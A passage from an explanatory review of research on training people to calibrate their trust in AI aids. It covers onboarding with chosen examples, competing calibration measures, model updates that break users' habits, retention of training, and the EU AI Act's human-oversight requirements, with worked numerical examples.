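The lesson about night photographs adds 40 correct answers and the one about blurred photographs adds 20, so the algorithm picks a night example first. Together, the lessons raise her accuracy from 81.5% to 87.5%. She learns to rely on the AI less in one lesson and more in the other, so a questionnaire about her general trust might show no change.

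The lessons work only if she applies them to the right photographs. If she mistook 100 of the ordinary photographs for night scenes because they looked dark, she would use her own answers on them and get ten fewer right. So the size of each region matters, and a description that also rules out similar-looking cases could be more useful than an example alone.

The objection to practice failures also applies to chosen examples. If the course consists of ten night photographs and ten blurred ones, the AI will be right on an average of 14.5 of these 20, or 72.5%, although it is right on 83.5% of all 1,000 photographs. A trainee might learn both lessons but assume that the AI is 72.5% accurate everywhere else, which is below her own 80%. She would then stop following it on the 700 ordinary photographs and get 560 right instead of 630. Her total would be 805, which is worse than before the training.

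Adding 20 ordinary photographs to the course would avoid this. The AI would be right on about 32.5 of the 40 examples, or 81%, just enough for her to keep following it. The algorithm gives these photographs no value because they leave her prior rule unchanged. But it assumes her prior rule stays the same outside the regions she has studied, and the experiments with practice failures give reason to doubt this.

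### What onboarding achieved

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested their method with crowd workers, who used an AI's help to answer questions that required combining several facts. The workers' performance improved when they drew the right lessons from the examples, but not all of them did. Comparing the two groups is not a fair test of the teaching, because people who can work out the right lesson may simply be better at the task.

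The plain-language rules were partly an answer to this problem, since trainees who read the lesson do not have to discover it themselves. In the 2023 experiments, onboarding made people more accurate when they looked for traffic lights in road images with an AI's help, but not when they answered multiple-choice questions.

The formula for the gain suggests one way a well-designed course could achieve nothing. If the AI is better than the person in every region and she already follows it, no lesson can improve her decisions. The same is true if she already ignores it wherever she should. A null result can therefore mean either that the teaching failed or that there was little to teach. An experimenter can tell which by first calculating how accurate people would be if they followed every rule perfectly.

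Li and Steyvers found that feedback can teach people a good deal without specially chosen examples. A group that gets onboarding has usually had more practice and feedback than a group that starts the task without onboarding, and it might do better for that reason alone. To show that the choice of examples matters, an experimenter has to give the comparison group the same number of randomly chosen examples, with the same feedback.

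## Whether trained perceptions last, transfer and improve performance

A trainee can finish a course with more accurate beliefs about an aid and still do no better at work. She may not act on the new beliefs, or they may lead to the same decisions as before. She may forget them, or a software update may make them wrong. Researchers also have to establish that the beliefs improved, and the usual measures of calibration can give conflicting results.

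### Three ways of scoring calibration

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) started from more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. Experiments qualified only if they compared people's trust with what the system could do, which excluded those that only tested whether an explanation raised trust.

In most of the 96 papers, researchers gave people systems of different reliability and checked whether they trusted the better system more. This shows whether people can tell the systems apart, but not whether they trust both too much. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, but someone whose trust changes too much whenever reliability changes can still show a high correlation. In 18 papers, researchers measured behaviour, and some compared it with the best possible behaviour. In one experiment, participants could search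 images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate the job to an aid. The researchers calculated how many images each participant should delegate, so they could tell whether someone delegated too many or too few. But people may delegate because they want less work, not only because they trust the aid.

The same operators can rank differently on these scores. Suppose an operator uses two aids equally often. Aid A is right 90% of the time and aid B 60%. She is right 75% of the time on her own, knows this, and follows an aid only if she thinks it is more accurate than she is.

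| Her estimate for A | Her estimate for B | Average error | What she does | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 15 points | Follows both | 75% |
| 70% | 65% | 12.5 points | Follows neither | 75% |
| 76% | 74% | 14 points | Follows A only | 82.5% |

All three operators rate A above B, so they would all pass the most common test. The operator in the second row has the most accurate estimates, but the one in the third row makes the best decisions.

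Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from 2012 to June 2022. They found no single definition of appropriate trust and noted that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide to the available measures, notes that newcomers to the field often write their own questionnaires without validating them.

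### When questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Operators' trust in an aid may not match how much they rely on it. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices using the same diagnostic aid. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, but the certified screeners were more likely to follow the aid's alarms and to accept its judgement that a bag was safe. Trust ratings correlated with following alarms only among the novices, and did not correlate with accepting the all-clear in either group. The behavioural results came from just 12 certified screeners and 15 novices. In groups that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

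Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, give two reasons to expect such mismatches. Questionnaires mostly ask what people think of the system, whereas behaviour also depends on how risky the situation seems. And people usually fill in questionnaires between tasks, by which time their trust may have changed.

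Hartzler and colleagues therefore had 28 people update a trust score while they directed simulated drones in search of tornado survivors. The suggested flight paths switched between good and poor every three minutes without notice. People behaved more trustingly when they reported more trust, so measuring behavior and reported trust at the same moment seems to remove some of the disagreement.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Whether a course with that result seemed successful would depend on whether researchers measured trainees' estimates of reliability or their decisions.

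### What people think of their own calibration

People's answers about whether their trust is well calibrated cannot show whether it is, though they are easier to collect than direct measurements. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated, among other things, how well their trust matched its performance and how well they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also rated their trust as better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who gave higher calibration ratings relied on the system more (0.60).

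Rehman says that the survey measured perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration, and did not measure how well any of the systems performed. We would also expect the first result from people who trust too much. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot is nearly always right will report high trust and say that her trust fits its performance. If a course made her less sure of her own judgement, her perceived calibration score would fall even if her actual calibration had improved.

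Walker and colleagues argue for judging calibration rather than measuring it, at least for automated driving, because a judgement gives more insight into how, when and why people use the system. That may be true, but a trainer still needs the system's actual record to know whether drivers' beliefs became more accurate.

Calibration presupposes someone who knows which of the system's answers were correct, as Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, and sometimes no one does. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter from the coming storm, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The AI was right about which path was shorter, but waiting for the fog to clear might have been wiser than taking either. Calibration is a workable goal for pump controllers and baggage scanners,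 but much less so for an AI that advises people on what to do with their lives.

### Why better calibration may not improve results

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested the assumption behind most of this training, that people with better-calibrated trust perform better. Participants used an aid whose reliability rose or fell from block to block through 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Calibration was only minimally associated with how well they did the task or detected the aid's failures.

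The aid's range of reliability could explain much of this. If a participant was right less than 80% of the time on her own, following the aid was better in every block than ignoring it. She might notice every change in its reliability and still have no reason to act differently.

Knowing an average helps even less with detecting failures, which takes resolution or evidence about the particular case.

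A large error in an operator's belief about an aid's accuracy can also reduce performance less than a small one. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The operator is right 60% of the time on the hardest half of cases, 85% on the next 30%, and 97% on the easiest 20%. She knows which cases are which, and follows the aid whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is.

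| What she believes the aid's accuracy to be | When she follows it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Never | 75% |
| 60% to 85% | On the hardest half | 85% |
| 85% to 97% | On all but the easiest fifth | 83% |
| Above 97% | Always | 80% |

If an aid is right 80% of the time, an operator who believes it is right 61% of the time does as well as possible, while one who believes it is right 86% of the time does slightly worse, even though the second belief is more accurate. The size of people's errors in estimating the aid's accuracy might therefore have almost no correlation with their scores, even if everyone acted on their beliefs.

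Training should improve results most when it changes an operator's belief enough that she should act differently, when such cases are common or have serious consequences, and when she is free to act on what she has learned. If her employer requires her to follow the aid or to check every answer, knowing more about the aid will do little to improve her accuracy.

### Knowing how good the aid is and using it well

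Operators may also fail to act on what they know. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and could leave the inspection to its automation. When the weather turned bad, the automation became less accurate than the people. They could see and hear the weather change, and an indicator showed that the automation's reliability had dropped sharply. People who received no further prompts still kept relying on it.

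Other groups received a cue when they seemed to be relying on the automation too much or too little. They were better at telling potholes from undamaged road in the bad weather, but the difference was clearly significant only for the group that received spoken or written messages, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The well-timed cues seem to have helped these participants in a way that displaying a reliability figure did not.

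Even someone who relies on an aid at the right times may combine its advice with her own judgement poorly. Researchers often measure how well a person or machine separates targets from non-targets with a number called d′ ("d prime"), which is zero for guessing. If the operator and the aid make independent errors and each can indicate how strong the evidence is, the best possible team achieves:

d′(team) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²)

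When half of all cases contain targets, an unbiased operator who is right 75% of the time has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.35, and an aid that is right 80% of the time has a d′ of about 1.68. Together they could reach a d′ of 2.16, or 86% correct. An operator who knows both accuracies exactly, and so always follows the aid, is right 80% of the time because she ignores her own evidence.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compared people using an automated aid with several models of how a person and an aid might work together. People's performance was closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of the ideal. Performance was similar whether the aid gave a yes-or-no answer or a graded one. Teaching operators how reliable an aid is therefore addresses only part of this shortfall.

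### Benefits that an accuracy score can miss

Operators can make up for poor automation by working harder. Wischnewski and colleagues report that in Lee and Moray's simulated plant, lasting faults lowered trust but not performance, and that Lee and Moray thought the operators compensated by using their own skill and doing more work. An operator who learned exactly when to step in might produce the same output with much less effort, and a researcher who recorded only output would miss the benefit.

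Training can also improve safety while raising average trust in a less capable vehicle. A researcher who expected good training to lower that trust would count the rise as a failure. In an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, also described by Wischnewski and colleagues, people learned what an automated vehicle could and could not do. Their trust rose whether the vehicle was highly capable or not, and those with the less capable vehicle had fewer accidents. Someone who knows a car's limits can reasonably feel safer in it because she knows when to take over.

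A link between trust and performance is not evidence that trust is calibrated, because people who trust a good system more will tend to do better whether or not they have judged it accurately. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports such a link. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. Their trust in the system and their self-confidence beforehand were both associated with how well they did with its help.

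### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

Operators usually have to learn about a system that its developers keep changing. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of person and AI less accurate, because the new version makes errors in cases where the person has learned to trust it. They had previously found that people work better with an AI whose errors follow a simple pattern.

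Suppose an AI handles 800 cases during the day and 200 at night. The operator is right 75% of the time, day and night, and has learned to use her own answer at night.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy by day | 95% | 88% |
| AI's accuracy at night | 50% | 95% |
| AI's accuracy overall | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Team, if she uses her own answer at night | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Team, if she always follows the AI | 86.0% | 89.4% |

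The update raises the AI's accuracy by 3.4 points but lowers the team's by 5.6 if the operator keeps her old habit. Retraining her to follow the AI at night recovers four of those points. It can't recover the rest because the new version's errors, unlike the old version's, are not concentrated where she can cover for them. Retraining is therefore necessary, but the team would have done better without the update.

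Bansal and colleagues measure how compatible an update is with what the user has learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 860 cases right. If the new version gets 56 of those wrong, its compatibility is 804/860, or about 93%. Bansal and colleagues tested three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that ordinary machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new errors more heavily when developers retrain the AI. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, but users have less to relearn.

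Operators are unlikely to work out on their own what has changed. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reacted slowly to changes in an aid's reliability. Participants thought an aid whose reliability had dropped from 100% to 80% was worse than one that had been 80% reliable throughout, and they underestimated aids that improved. An operator who has stopped consulting the AI at night may take especially long to discover that the update fixed it.

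To benefit from the update, she needs the new figures for day and night, not just the new average, and some practice with cases where the old habit now fails.

### Whether training lasts

The main evidence on how long trained perceptions last comes from experiments that tested people days or weeks after training, and it suggests that people lose some parts of a lesson faster than others. In the simulated plant experiment with 45 participants, differences in trust from training disappeared during a test a week later, but people who had practised only with missed faults were still prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Within two months, drivers forgot limits of the automation that they had read about but not encountered. Neither result shows that a habit of checking lasts for a year.

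The memory model of Lebiere and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a refresher could help. In it, an experience t days ago contributes t^(−d) to how easily a person recalls similar ones. If d is 0.5, three practice failures on the first day together contribute 3 × 180^(−0.5), or 0.22, after 180 days. A single failure 30 days before then contributes 0.18. So one refresher case in the fifth month would do nearly as much for an operator's memory at six months as three extra cases at the start.

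This is only what a model implies, but it suggests that trainers should spread practice out instead of fitting it all into an initial course. A prompt during use, like the drone cue, avoids the problem of forgetting. But it requires the designer to know when the automation is likely to be wrong, and the system is often hard to trust because that is difficult to predict.

### From the laboratory to work

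Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on calibration methods and found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies, so none of the papers tested a method at work. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts. Only two papers concerned medicine. The reviewers excluded many other medical papers because the researchers aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

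Results from students may not carry over to professionals. The certified baggage screeners followed the aid more than the novices did, so a course that encourages novices to use such an aid more might be pointless or harmful for professionals. But in the drone experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, performance did not differ significantly between people who had operated drones before and those who hadn't, though only five of the 28 participants had.

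A simulator also changes what trainees expect. Trainees who know that an instructor is about to make the automation fail will watch it closely. Their performance shows that they can notice the failure when they are looking for it, but at work they may go months without a reason to look.

When failures are rare, it is hard to test whether what operators learn in training carries over to their work. Suppose untrained operators miss 40% of an aid's failures and training would halve that rate. A researcher would need about 82 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the aid fails once in 1,000 uses and each operator uses it 500 times a year, the study would have to follow 328 operators across both groups for a year. An employer could instead use planned test failures, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, but staff might learn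 to recognise the tests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human understanding of some AI systems despite this lack of evidence from workplaces. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to use it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

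Article 4 is broader. In its original 2024 wording, it required providers and users of any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, taking into account the staff's experience and how they would use the system.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

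None of these articles sets a test of whether an overseer can tell good output from bad. An organisation could teach staff that people tend to rely on AI too much, record their attendance, and reasonably claim to have trained them. Yet 18 of Manzey and colleagues' 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis even after a specific warning to check every one.
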